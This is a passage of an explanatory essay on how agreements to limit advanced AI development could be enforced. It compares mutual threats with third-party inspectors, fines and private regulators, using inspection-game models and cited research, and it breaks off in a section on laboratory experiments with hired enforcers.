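# Can a third-party body replace threats in enforcing AI agreements?

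## Keeping an AI agreement by threats or by a third party

In an AI agreement, developers (companies or state projects that build advanced AI) or the states that host them promise each other to limit how they develop or use AI. They might cap the computing power used to train a single model, ban a line of research, or pause frontier work for a few years. Each party gains if all of them hold back, but each has reason to fear that another won't. No world government exists to make states keep such a promise.

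The parties can enforce the agreement themselves through coercive threats, in which each warns that it will harm any party that breaks the agreement. The threatened harm can be mild, such as dropping its own limits if the other side does, or it can be an act of war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, cites a magazine article in which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky urged governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that violates a moratorium.

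Alternatively, the parties can set up a third-party body, separate from all of them, and give it some of the work, as states gave nuclear inspection to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). How much of the threat can such a body replace? Any organisation with a staff and a budget also acquires interests of its own, so how far will those interests depart from what its creators wanted?

### Five tasks, and who does them

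"Enforcement" is a loose word for at least five different jobs:

1. Making the rules: setting the cap, and deciding what counts towards it as the technology changes.
2. Inspecting: counting chips, visiting data centres, reading training records.
3. Finding a breach: judging that what the inspectors saw is a violation and not a permitted use or a clerical error.
4. Choosing the penalty, which is the loss a violator suffers because someone found the breach.
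5. Carrying the penalty out.

A body can hold one of these powers without the others. In the nuclear regime, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it, the IAEA interprets states' commitments and reports violations, while the UN Security Council may impose sanctions. A draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lets a technical body set and clarify the limits quickly but gives every member of an executive council a veto over its decisions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways for one party to gain confidence that another is following the rules. It reasonably leaves the response to violations outside its scope, but stopping violations takes more than detecting them.

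Political scientists call handing over a task delegation. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines it as a conditional and revocable grant of authority that lets an agent act on behalf of a principal. In an AI agreement, the principal is a state, a company or a group of them, and the agent is the third-party body, not a software agent. Agency slack is action by the agent that its principal doesn't want. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into shirking, where the agent makes too little effort, and slippage, where it shifts policy towards its own preferences. A related problem is capture, where the body comes to serve one member, or the developers it inspects, at the expense of its principals as a whole.

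Revocable authority makes it harder for a third-party body to hold parties to an agreement. Parties create such a body partly to bind themselves in advance to things they may later prefer not to do, such as accepting a penalty. But a party that can withdraw its grant of authority can do so when it is about to be inspected.

### What a threat can do

A small game shows what a third-party body would have to replace. Two developers, A and B, have agreed to a limit. In every round, each either keeps to it or breaks it without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

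| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks the limit | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and B play only once, the agreement has no effect, because they face a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both break it and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

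When the developers face the same choice every round, A can threaten to break the limit for good if the other developer ever breaks it, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. Suppose each developer values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one, so that with δ = 0.9, a gain next round counts for nine tenths of the same gain now. Keeping the limit forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A developer that gives the next round at least half the weight of this one will therefore keep the agreement if it believes the threat.

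That condition is easy to meet, but it assumes that B notices the breach immediately. If B notices only after four rounds, the breaker collects 5 four times before the payoff drops to 1. The condition then becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so each developer must value the next round at least about 0.84 times as much as the present one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, included a similar detection lag in a general model of agreements between states. With the payoffs above, his condition for an enforceable deal gives the same result: the value of the future can fall by no more than half over the whole lag. He points out that if states could detect and answer a breach instantly, none would gain by reneging and there would be no enforcement problem.

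Cutting the inspection lag from four rounds to one lets the threat deter fairly impatient developers as well as very patient ones. But inspection does not replace the threat, because if B keeps to the limit whatever the inspectors report, A can break it openly and collect 5 in every round.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point about nuclear test bans in a study for the RAND Corporation. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's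 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls that Iklé, in a later article on the same problem, had little faith in merely restorative measures. A violator gains if he escapes detection, and such measures leave him no worse off if he is caught than he would have been without the agreement.

Grim trigger is a restorative measure in this sense, since it returns both developers to the payoff of 1 each that they had with no agreement. It deters in the game only because 1 is much worse for the breaker than 3. A developer that expects to do nearly as well in an open race would lose little from it.

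### What is wrong with mutual threats

Even when threats deter cheating, they have three defects, of which false alarms probably do the most harm in ordinary use. Under grim trigger, a single mistaken report ends the agreement for good. If the chance of a mistake is 5 percent in each round, an agreement that both sides keep has only about a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, raise the same concern about communities that police themselves by withdrawing cooperation, and cite accounts of Somalia in which small offences set off major feuds. A milder threat, such as breaking the limit for five rounds and then returning to it, makes the agreement more likely to survive a mistake, but it also punishes real cheating less.

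Punishment also hurts the punisher. Once B carries out its threat, B too gets 1 a round, down from 3. If the breaker apologises and offers to return to the limit, both sides do better if B forgives it, and a developer that foresees this has less reason to fear the threat. According to Roberts, Iklé thought a state must show it is ready for a "double sacrifice": heavier defence spending and the risk of stepped-up military competition.

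The sacrifice could be even larger with AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier development between two rival powers, each of which can respond to a secret advance by restarting its own programme. With his baseline numbers, restarting is the better response. He then uses the risks from the scenario that supplies many of his inputs, in which an all-out race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leading power now prefers not to respond, so its threat to restart is empty, and no amount of monitoring deters a secret advance until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Gan presents these numbers as illustrative, but the logic is general. A threat to resume a race becomes less believable as the race becomes more dangerous.

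The remaining problem with threats is escalation. Iklé favoured threats that go beyond restoring the old situation because they deter better. But a developer or state threatened this way may retaliate, and neither side can be sure how far the conflict will go.

*The Manhattan Trap* takes a more hopeful view. It treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In the game above, this means lowering the lone breaker's payoff from 5 to, for example, 2. Each side then does best to keep the limit if its rival does, and would break it only for fear that the rival is about to. The paper argues that once leaders understand how dangerous the race is, the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce the agreement, and a third party would have to do little more than inspect and reassure. The argument is sound if the payoff really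 is 2, but leaders act on the payoff they believe in. If even one government is convinced that it can win safely, it will act as if the payoff were still 5.

### Letting a third party fine the breaker

Now suppose a third-party body inspects both developers and can punish them. If a developer breaks the limit, the body detects the breach with probability p and takes an amount F from that developer. The average penalty for a breach is therefore p × F.

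If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 − pF by breaking it, so keeping is better when pF is above 2. If B breaks the limit, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 − pF by breaking it, so keeping is better when pF is above 1. When pF is above 2, then, A does best by keeping the limit whatever B does, and doesn't need to trust, watch or threaten B. This condition doesn't depend on the discount factor δ, so the fine works even on a developer that cares only about the current round.

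The body doesn't have to catch every breach. If it finds half of them, a fine above 4 is enough, and if it finds one in twenty, the fine must be above 40. Mistakes matter less than under grim trigger, because a developer who is wrongly accused pays one fine and the agreement continues. If the body fines an innocent developer with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q) × F > 2.

A body too weak to meet the condition can still help. Suppose a breach carries an expected fine of 1, the rival notices it by the next round, and the agreement and its fines then lapse. The breaker now gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, so the threat to break the limit for good deters any developer with a δ of at least one third, instead of the one half needed without the fine. Developers with a δ from one third up to one half are impatient enough that neither the fine nor the threat would deter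 them alone, but the two together do.

A high p and a high F are both hard to achieve. The detection probability p depends on how often and how well the body inspects, and on how much equipment a cheat needs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. They warn that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would allow more actors to violate the agreement. Every enforcement policy has what they call a breaking point, the level of required computing power at which it stops working. In the game, a fall in required computing power lowers p, so F has to rise to compensate.

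Inside one country, a regulator can collect F from companies because it can use the state's courts and police. A body enforcing an agreement between states has no equivalent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests several penalties for AI: revoking the licences that let chips run offline, making chips shut themselves down, and restricting trade with the violator. Other states have to carry out the trade restrictions, at some cost to themselves. The chip measures are closer to a deposit that every party pays beforehand and loses if it cheats, which is attractive because nobody has to seize anything by force. They work only if the violator can't bypass the controls or buy other chips, and if someone outside its reach operates the controls.

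When the members of an agreement must enforce it themselves, each has to decide whether to take part. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game-theoretic study of the dispute over Greenland, finds two stable outcomes in a case like this. Either members enforce the rule because they expect the others to, or they stand aside because they expect the others to stand aside. The study also notes that enforcement depended most on the United States, the member most likely to break the alliance's norm. An AI agreement could easily have the same problem, since the states with the most computing power have the most to gain from a breach and the most to contribute to punishing one.

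If nobody will collect, F is zero. The body is then an inspectorate, and the developers are back to threatening each other.

### When the penalty comes too late

Everything so far assumes that a developer that breaks the agreement is still weak enough to punish when the breach is discovered. With advanced AI, that may be false. A developer that secretly breaks the limit might gain a decisive lead, an advantage so large that its rivals can no longer catch up or punish it. Threatening to resume racing would then have little effect because the developer would already have won, and a fine would have little effect if the developer could refuse to pay.

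This calculation for the repeated game assumes that a developer who breaks the agreement gets 5 per round forever if nobody finds the breach in time, and 1 per round otherwise. It ignores the few rounds before either outcome. If s is the chance that someone finds the breach in time, breaking the agreement is worth an average of 5 − 4s per round and keeping it is worth 3, so the agreement holds only if s is at least one half. Greater patience (δ closer to 1) doesn't help, because a more patient developer also values the lead more. Finding the breach with certainty a month after the window has closed doesn't help either.

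Gan calculates how such a window might shrink during a pause. In his example, one power trails the other by six months and both have paused, but both keep adding chips, which doubles their computing power every six months. A secret programme that starts on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. One that starts a year into the pause needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to raise the alarm is therefore fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two powers hasn't changed. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months.

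Monitoring also costs money, and in the example the two powers no longer find it worth paying for after about 19 months. If it cost half as much, the agreement would last nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, they would never sign.

Gan assumes that being overtaken during the pause is itself a decisive loss. In his own calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The problem is therefore as bad as he describes only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower can exploit it before the leader catches up.

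A third-party body can help by finding breaches sooner or by making a head start harder to build. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that can enforce rules on their own use, argues that a well-designed verification scheme would probably make an agreement more stable because a defector who can build only a small lead has less to gain. But in Gan's model, a finding deters only because the other power can still restart, so the inspectors' role is to give that power time to act on its threat.

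### Removed, moved or made rarer

One possibility is that a third-party body removes coercion. Developers then keep the limit because they no longer gain by breaking it, and nobody stands ready to use force or withdraw cooperation. This would be true of a trust dilemma with good inspection, and nearly true of a deposit that a violator cannot get back.

The body may instead shift the threats to an outsider. A and B stop threatening each other, but only because a court, a powerful state or the other members now threaten both of them. That can be an improvement, because an outsider with no stake in the race may be calmer and fairer than a frightened rival. But it leaves open who would make the outsider act.

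Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat that question most exactly. In their model, a group of producers can cooperate or shirk, and an enforcer can punish shirkers at some loss to himself. In the arrangement they study most closely, he punishes an offender once and then everyone goes back to cooperating. If he fails to punish, all cooperation collapses. He depends on that cooperation, so the threat of collapse that producers previously used against one another now gives him a reason to punish shirkers.

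If each unit of effort the enforcer spends on punishment does at least one unit of harm to the offender, relying on the enforcer alone sustains the most cooperation. Adding a boycott by the other producers would backfire, because it would reduce the future cooperation that makes punishing worthwhile for the enforcer. If the punishments do less harm than that, the best arrangement combines them with a boycott.

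The same model illustrates how a third party could make coercion rarer. Nobody punishes anybody as long as all goes well, and the agreement breaks down by accident only if a producer errs and the enforcer then errs too. If each errs 5 percent of the time, independently, the agreement collapses about once in 400 rounds. Under grim trigger, with the same error rate, it would last about 20 rounds. However, this version of the model assumes that the enforcer sees every offence and loses everything if he ignores one. An inspector of AI developers would detect offences less reliably and, depending on who pays the inspector's salary, perhaps have much less to lose.

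## How an inspector's own incentives set the rate of cheating

In the two-developer game, a fine F deters cheating if pF is large enough, where p is the chance that the third-party body finds a breach. That calculation treats p as fixed. In practice, inspectors decide how often to look, and they look more when they expect to find something. Developers decide whether to cheat based on how often they expect inspectors to come. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which the inspector has costs and rewards of its own. In the simplest version, those costs and rewards determine how much cheating occurs, and the size of the penalty has no effect.

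### A game between a developer and an inspector

The developer either keeps the limit or breaks it, and the body either inspects or doesn't. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and an inspection always reveals a breach. A developer that breaks the limit gains b if the body doesn't inspect and loses F if it does, where F is net of anything the developer gained from the breach. Each inspection costs the body c. Catching a breach brings the body a reward r, such as prestige or a larger budget, and missing one does it harm h, such as blame or danger. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

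| | Body inspects | Body does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer breaks the limit | −F, r − c | b, −h |
| Developer keeps the limit | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

If r + h is greater than c, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. A body that always inspects deters the developer, so its inspections waste money. If it stops inspecting, the developer breaks the limit, and the body has a reason to inspect again. In the only equilibrium, the body inspects at random and the developer breaks the limit at random, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

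Let i be the probability that the body inspects. Breaking the limit is then worth (1 − i)b − iF to the developer on average, and keeping it is worth 0. The developer would always cheat if the first amount were positive and never cheat if it were negative, so it randomizes between cheating and complying only if that amount is 0, which means i = b/(b + F).

Let v be the probability that the developer breaks the limit. Inspecting is worth vr − c to the body, and not inspecting is worth −vh. The two are equal when v = c/(r + h).

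If b = 10, F = 10, c = 1, r = 4 and h = 6, the body inspects 10/20, or half, of cases, and developers break the limit in 1/10 of all cases.

### Why a heavier penalty changes nothing

Each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty F rises from 10 to 30, cheating at first becomes less attractive. But the inspecting body then expects fewer breaches and inspects less, until it checks only a quarter of cases (10/40). At that rate, developers are as tempted to cheat as before, and they still break the limit 10 percent of the time.

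Tsebelis (1989) made this result famous in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. Someone without an umbrella who stays home because rain is likely only has to weigh probabilities, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who adapt. Tsebelis called treating the driver's problem like the umbrella problem the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Spengler (2012) explains in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* that Tsebelis's main target was the economist Gary Becker, who had shown in 1968 that the most efficient way to deter crime is to combine very heavy penalties with very little detection work. Becker's conclusion holds if the chance of detection is fixed, but not if an inspector chooses it.

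A heavier penalty saves money, because the body makes half as many visits for the same amount of cheating. But in an AI agreement, the undetected breaches are the dangerous ones, and these become more common. With F at 10, the body misses half of the breaches, so 5 percent of all cases are undetected breaches. With F at 30, it misses three quarters of them, and the figure rises to 7.5 percent.

### A rival state and a salaried inspectorate

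If a rival state does the inspecting, a missed breach could endanger its security, so h, the inspector's loss from a miss, might be 46. With everything else as in the original example, developers then break the limit in 1/(4 + 46), or 2 percent, of cases. If the inspector is instead a body whose staff would be embarrassed by a miss but would keep their jobs, h might be 1, and violations rise to 1/(4 + 1), or 20 percent.

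The state and the body each inspect in half of all cases, because the inspection rate depends only on what the developer stands to gain and lose. Counting inspections therefore wouldn't distinguish them. Unlike the state, the body finds an inspection worthwhile only when cheating is common, so cheating rises to the level that makes inspection worthwhile.

Even with professional staff and a full calendar of visits, a third-party inspector can leave much more cheating in place than a frightened rival would. This is a serious drawback, but states may have good reasons to accept it, since a rival's inspectors could steal technical secrets or invent a breach for political advantage.

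An inspector can also misjudge how much harm a missed violation will do. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), a theoretical study of inspections, gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. From the early 2000s, the US aviation regulator tried to save money by increasingly letting manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all its own work. Two crashes within five months then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation put much of the blame on poor oversight.

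In the formula, raising the weakly motivated body's reward for a catch from 4 to 49 lowers the cheating rate from 20 percent to 2 percent, the same as under the rival. Cutting the body's own cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect, since 0.1/(4 + 1) is also 2 percent. Cutting the cost looks easier, because if the members give the body money that it can spend only on inspections, it saves nothing by skipping one. However, that cost, c, also includes the trouble of offending a powerful member, which no budget can cover. Large rewards for catches also have problems, as the work on private AI regulators below shows.

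### Imperfect inspections and very large gains

Real inspections miss some breaches. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), an evolutionary study of the inspection game, accounts for this with a parameter for the efficiency of inspection. If an inspection finds an existing breach with probability d, the inspection rate becomes b/(d(b + F)) and the violation rate becomes c/(d(r + h)). In the original example, if inspections find four in five breaches, the inspection rate rises from 50 to 62.5 percent and the violation rate rises from 10 to 12.5 percent.

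If d falls below one half, the equilibrium disappears. Even a body that inspects every case catches fewer than half of the violators. Since a violator gains as much from escaping detection as it loses from being caught, developers gain on average by cheating, and all of them do.

The penalty, F, matters again when inspections miss breaches. If an inspection finds 40 percent of breaches, all developers break the limit when F is 10, but only 25 percent do when F is 30, because the body can then achieve a high enough chance of detection to deter them. Raising F further leaves the figure at 25 percent. Too few staff has the same effect. If the body can inspect only a fifth of cases, every developer cheats until F reaches 40, even if its inspections never miss a breach. Tsebelis's result therefore applies to a body that could inspect more but doesn't find it worthwhile, while one already inspecting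 at full capacity still needs a heavy penalty to deter cheating.

The size of the penalty, F, becomes critical when the gain from cheating, b, is very large, as it would be for a developer that expects a decisive lead in AI. To deter anyone at all, F must be at least b(1 − d)/d, where d is the share of breaches the inspectors find. If b is 1,000, F must be about 111 when they find nine breaches in ten, and 1,000 when they find half. A breach found too late to stop the lead has to count as a miss, so d may be well below what the inspectors' technical skill would suggest.

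A large b also widens the gap between a rival's incentive to inspect carefully and a salaried body's. The more a developer could gain by cheating, the more its rival stands to lose from a miss, so the rival's h tends to rise with b. An inspector's salary does not. A state will look very hard for a breach that could end its independence, while the staff of a third-party body may treat the inspection as routine unless someone gives them a reason not to.

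### When the body's payoffs move with the penalty

Tsebelis's result also depends on the fine, F, affecting only the developer's payoffs. Suppose the inspector receives a fixed reward of 3 for each catch plus a tenth of the fine. At F = 10, its total reward, r, is 4 and the violation rate is 10 percent, as before. At F = 30, r is 6 and the rate falls to 1/12, or about 8 percent. Heavier fines now reduce cheating because they give the inspector more reason to look for it.

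A harsher penalty can also lower the inspectors' reward for catching a violation, which seems more likely in an agreement between great powers. If a finding would set off trade sanctions or a military strike, the inspectors may dread making one. Suppose that raising F to 30 turns their reward for a catch from a gain of 4 into a loss of 2. The violation rate then rises to 1/(6 − 2), or 25 percent. A severe threat can therefore produce more cheating than a milder one if the inspectors don't want to be responsible for triggering it.

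Spengler found another exception when he added a third player. In his game, a briber offers an official money for a favour, the official decides whether to deliver it, and an inspector decides whether to inspect. Heavier penalties for officials who deliver the favour reduce the number of completed corrupt deals, but heavier penalties for bribers increase it. The inspector gains more from uncovering a completed deal than from uncovering a bribe that led nowhere, so when fewer people offer bribes, inspecting stays worthwhile only if a larger share of those bribes lead to completed deals. In equilibrium, that share rises enough to increase the total number of completed deals.

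If this result carries over to an AI agreement, members worried about developers buying clean reports should concentrate punishment on the inspector who signs a false report. But the result comes from a game that is played only once and in which all three players balance their incentives exactly, so it is better treated as a warning that intuition can mislead than as a rule for setting penalties.

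This balancing is odd even with two players, because at equilibrium the body gains equally from inspecting and not inspecting, so it has no reason to choose the exact rate that leaves the developer indifferent between cheating and complying. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) avoids assuming that inspectors choose this rate. It instead simulates populations of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles, because inspectors inspect less when crime falls, and crime then recovers. In smaller populations, chance eventually makes one type of behaviour die out. Heavy penalties and penalties barely larger than the gain from crime are both more likely to make crime die out than medium penalties are.

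However, when Ishikawa and Fontanari make inspectors extremely rare compared with citizens, the penalty loses its effect again. Worse, if crime starts below the level at which inspectors gain from inspecting, it eventually spreads to the whole population.

These results should be treated with caution because people in the simulations can only copy behaviour that somebody still practises, so cheating can never return once it has died out. A state or an AI company can think of cheating without an example to copy. The cycles are more relevant to AI agreements because they depend only on inspectors relaxing when things go well.

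### Binding the inspector to a rate

So far, the body has decided case by case whether an inspection is worthwhile. It could instead commit to an inspection rate in advance and tell developers what it is. In the original example, the body announces that it will inspect slightly more than half of all cases. Every developer then does better by keeping to the limit, so violations fall from 10 percent to zero, while the number of inspections barely changes. The body's average loss also falls, from 0.6 to about 0.5 per case, because its only remaining losses come from inspections.

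As Becker expected, a heavier penalty now makes it possible to deter everyone with fewer inspections. With F at 30, a promise to inspect just over a quarter of cases is enough, and it costs about half as much. *A game theoretic approach to lowering incentives to violate speed limits* (2024), a study of traffic policing in Finland, also finds that the order of moves matters. If police and drivers choose at the same time, drivers speed half the time. If the police move first, there is an equilibrium in which nobody speeds.

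The promise is hard to keep. Once every developer complies, the body loses 1 on each visit and finds no cheating, so it is tempted to skip visits. If developers suspect that it will, the rate of cheating returns to 10 percent.

The ability to commit to an inspection rate is useful only if the body wants to prevent breaches. If it inspects just over half of cases, nobody cheats and it loses 0.5 per case. If it inspects just under half, everybody cheats and it catches about half of them, for a payoff of ½(r − c) − ½h per case. When the reward for a catch, r, is 4 and h is 6, that payoff is −1.5, so the body prefers deterrence. Raising r to 7 brings the payoff to 0, so the body does better by inspecting slightly too little and collecting rewards for the violations it catches. The larger reward therefore raises the violation rate from zero to 100 percent.

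The body with h = 1 would make the same choice even at the original reward of 4. A missed violation does it little harm, so it benefits more from regular violations than from none. Members of an AI agreement should therefore write the inspection rate into the agreement, or let someone who would suffer from a breach set it, rather than leave the choice to a weakly motivated body.

In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, an inspector that can't commit to a plan of visits in advance can still secure full compliance if it visits on a fixed schedule. If it misses a scheduled visit, the inspected party concludes that nobody is watching any more and stops making an effort. The inspector therefore keeps visiting to protect its reputation for vigilance. Random visits don't create this incentive, because nobody can tell whether the inspector skipped a visit or the lottery never called for one. However, an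 inspector that can commit to random visits deters cheating at lower cost than one that follows a timetable.

Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that outsiders can supply this commitment, with one institution planning the inspections, another carrying them out, and the public able to check the records. For an AI agreement, one office might choose data centres by lottery and send the list to a separate inspectorate. After each round, the members could compare the list with the visits that took place and see whether the inspectorate had skipped any.

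The best argument for involving a third party in inspection may be that surprise visits require someone who can make the inspector carry them out. A fixed timetable works in Wagner and Knoepfle's model because lapses in compliance tend to last. Some AI breaches would last too, such as an undeclared building full of chips. But a developer that knew the date of the next visit could pause a forbidden training run and delete the records, and catching that takes surprise visits.

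The model also includes a way to reduce the number of inspections. A party that reports its own breach pays a smaller fine than if an inspector had discovered it, and it faces no visits until it reports that it complies again. If the fines were equal, the party would keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the next visit.

### Paying private regulators of AI companies

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies. It studies regulatory markets, a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield in which a government sets safety targets and requires each company to hire a licensed private regulator to check that it meets them. The regulators compete for business, which is meant to push them to invent better tests.

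In the model, companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. If the regulator catches it, the regulator slows it down, in the main example to half the speed of a safe company. The regulator first chooses whether to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality regulator pays for expert staff and good tools, catches an unsafe company with a probability of 0.6, and earns 1 less than a low-quality regulator, which catches nobody. Companies see which kind they face and follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality regulator.

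The government can't see a regulator's quality, so paying every regulator the same amount would change nothing. Bova and colleagues compare two other schemes. Under a bounty, the government pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. Under what they call vigilant incentives, it pays every regulator and takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. With their main payment of 1.2 per company, regulators earn the following on average.

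| Companies' strategy | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a regulator earns more by being low-quality, whatever kind of company it faces. A bigger bounty doesn't solve the problem. At 2 per catch, a high-quality regulator would earn 0.2 from companies that are always unsafe. But companies that adapt would become safe as soon as the regulator invested in better tools, so it would still have its costs but nobody to catch. It would then lower its standards, and those companies would become unsafe again.

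Bova and colleagues add that a bounty tempts regulators to exaggerate or fake violations, especially when companies are behaving well. They also warn that a reputation system can work as a hidden bounty if regulators win future contracts by exposing companies.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) describes a similar problem in ordinary law enforcement. Enforcers who earn money from detections hold back because strong deterrence would cut their income. In one of the paper's examples, detections peak when enforcers monitor with a probability of one half, because closer monitoring leaves fewer offences to find.

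Vigilant incentives change the last row of the table. A company that adapts behaves safely under the high-quality regulator, and that regulator keeps its payment and earns 0.2. The company behaves unsafely under the low-quality regulator, which loses the payment. If low-quality regulators never catch anyone, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of doing the job well, which is 1 here. In the inspection game, the government has raised h, the harm the inspector suffers from a miss, whereas the bounty raised r.

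The scheme doesn't work perfectly even in the model. Bova and colleagues simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something new. Many regulators choose high quality where it matters, but some don't, because once companies have become safe out of habit, a lazy regulator earns 1.2 and a diligent one 0.2 (top row of the table). Regulators then relax, and unsafe behaviour eventually returns, much as crime does in Ishikawa and Fontanari's cycles.

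For comparison, they model a government regulator that always inspects with the same 0.6 chance of success. It deters all unsafe behaviour in the range of cases where safety is worth the delay but companies would race anyway. They still favour the market because the government regulator also slows companies down when the risks are small and society would prefer speed, whereas private regulators give up in many of those cases. That advantage matters less for an agreement about catastrophic risks because, as they acknowledge, overregulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough.

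### What the paymaster has to see

Vigilant incentives require the government to find what its regulators missed. In the table, it finds every miss. If it instead finds each miss with probability m, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment g with probability 1 − m, and high quality pays better only if g × m is greater than 1. At a payment of 1.2, the government has to find more than five in six misses. If it finds one in four, it has to pay more than 4.

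Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs its own knowledge of cutting-edge systems and its own way to monitor companies. It would also have to estimate how often good regulators catch unsafe behaviour, perhaps by testing how reliable current audits are. This somewhat weakens the case for private regulators, since governments would hire them partly because they lack this expertise themselves. But the government doesn't have to repeat every inspection. It could re-examine a random sample of approved systems, or investigate accidents and whether the regulator should have foreseen them.

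Companies also have to be able to see how good a regulator is, or its quality can't influence what they do. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a later study that adds the users of AI systems to the game, similarly concludes that good regulation can't take hold if nobody can tell regulators who do the job properly from self-interested ones who cut corners to save money. Han and other researchers have continued this work in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which has language models play the parts in a regulation game, and *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), which looks at the media as an informal check on developers.

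*Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), the journal version of the 2023 study, reports that cutting the number of regulators from 50 to about 10 makes no difference, but cutting the number of companies to about 10 weakens the benefit. The most advanced AI development involves few companies, and an agreement between states might involve only two parties.

The model does not include regulatory capture. Bova and colleagues point out that regulators and companies hire from the same pool of people, and that a company expecting a huge prize could reward a friendly regulator with more than any government would pay. They think many competing regulators would be harder to capture than one. This is plausible, but a company that can choose its regulator can choose a lenient one, and Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators they believe will judge them favourably.

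The model assumes a single government that pays the regulator and has enough power to make every company accept it. No such government exists above states, and Bova and colleagues doubt that large economies would enforce rules that put them behind their rivals. Under a treaty, the members would have to fund the inspectorate in advance, use their own intelligence services to look for breaches it missed, and cut its funding or dismiss its leaders when they found one. A member would also have to be willing to reveal what its spies had seen, and the others would have to believe it.

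## Experiments with hired enforcers, bribed enforcers and paid auditors

In the inspection models, an enforcer already exists and everyone correctly works out their own advantage. In practice, parties might refuse to pay for an enforcer, and enforcers might take bribes. Researchers have tested both possibilities in experiments with people playing for money, and economists working with an Indian regulator have tested a way to keep paid auditors honest.

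### Hiring a program to punish

In *Gun for hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2012) used a public goods game, a laboratory version of the problem that parties to an agreement face. Four players get five tokens each. A player earns $3 for each token they keep, while each token put into a common pool pays $2 to all four players. Giving a token therefore costs the giver $1 but leaves the group as a whole $5 better off. Including a fixed payment of $1, each player earns $41 in the round if everyone gives all their tokens and $16 if nobody gives any.

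The enforcer was a computer program that fined only the player who gave least, taking just enough to leave that player $3 worse off than the player who gave second least. For example, if the four players gave 5, 4, 3 and 1 tokens, the one who gave 1 would be $6 ahead of the one who gave 3, so the program would deduct $9. The others would pay nothing, although two of them also held tokens back. Players who tied for last place all paid, and if all four gave the same amount but less than five tokens, each paid $3.

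Such a narrow penalty works because nobody wants to be the lowest contributor. A player who expects the lowest contribution to be 1 does better by giving 2, but the others can work this out too, so the lowest contribution keeps rising until everyone gives all five tokens, which is the only equilibrium. As contributions rise, the two lowest tend to be close together, which keeps the deductions small. The program also needs data on only those two contributions. Andreoni and Gee compare the program to traffic police who stop the fastest car on the road, so that a driver can avoid a ticket by being second fastest.

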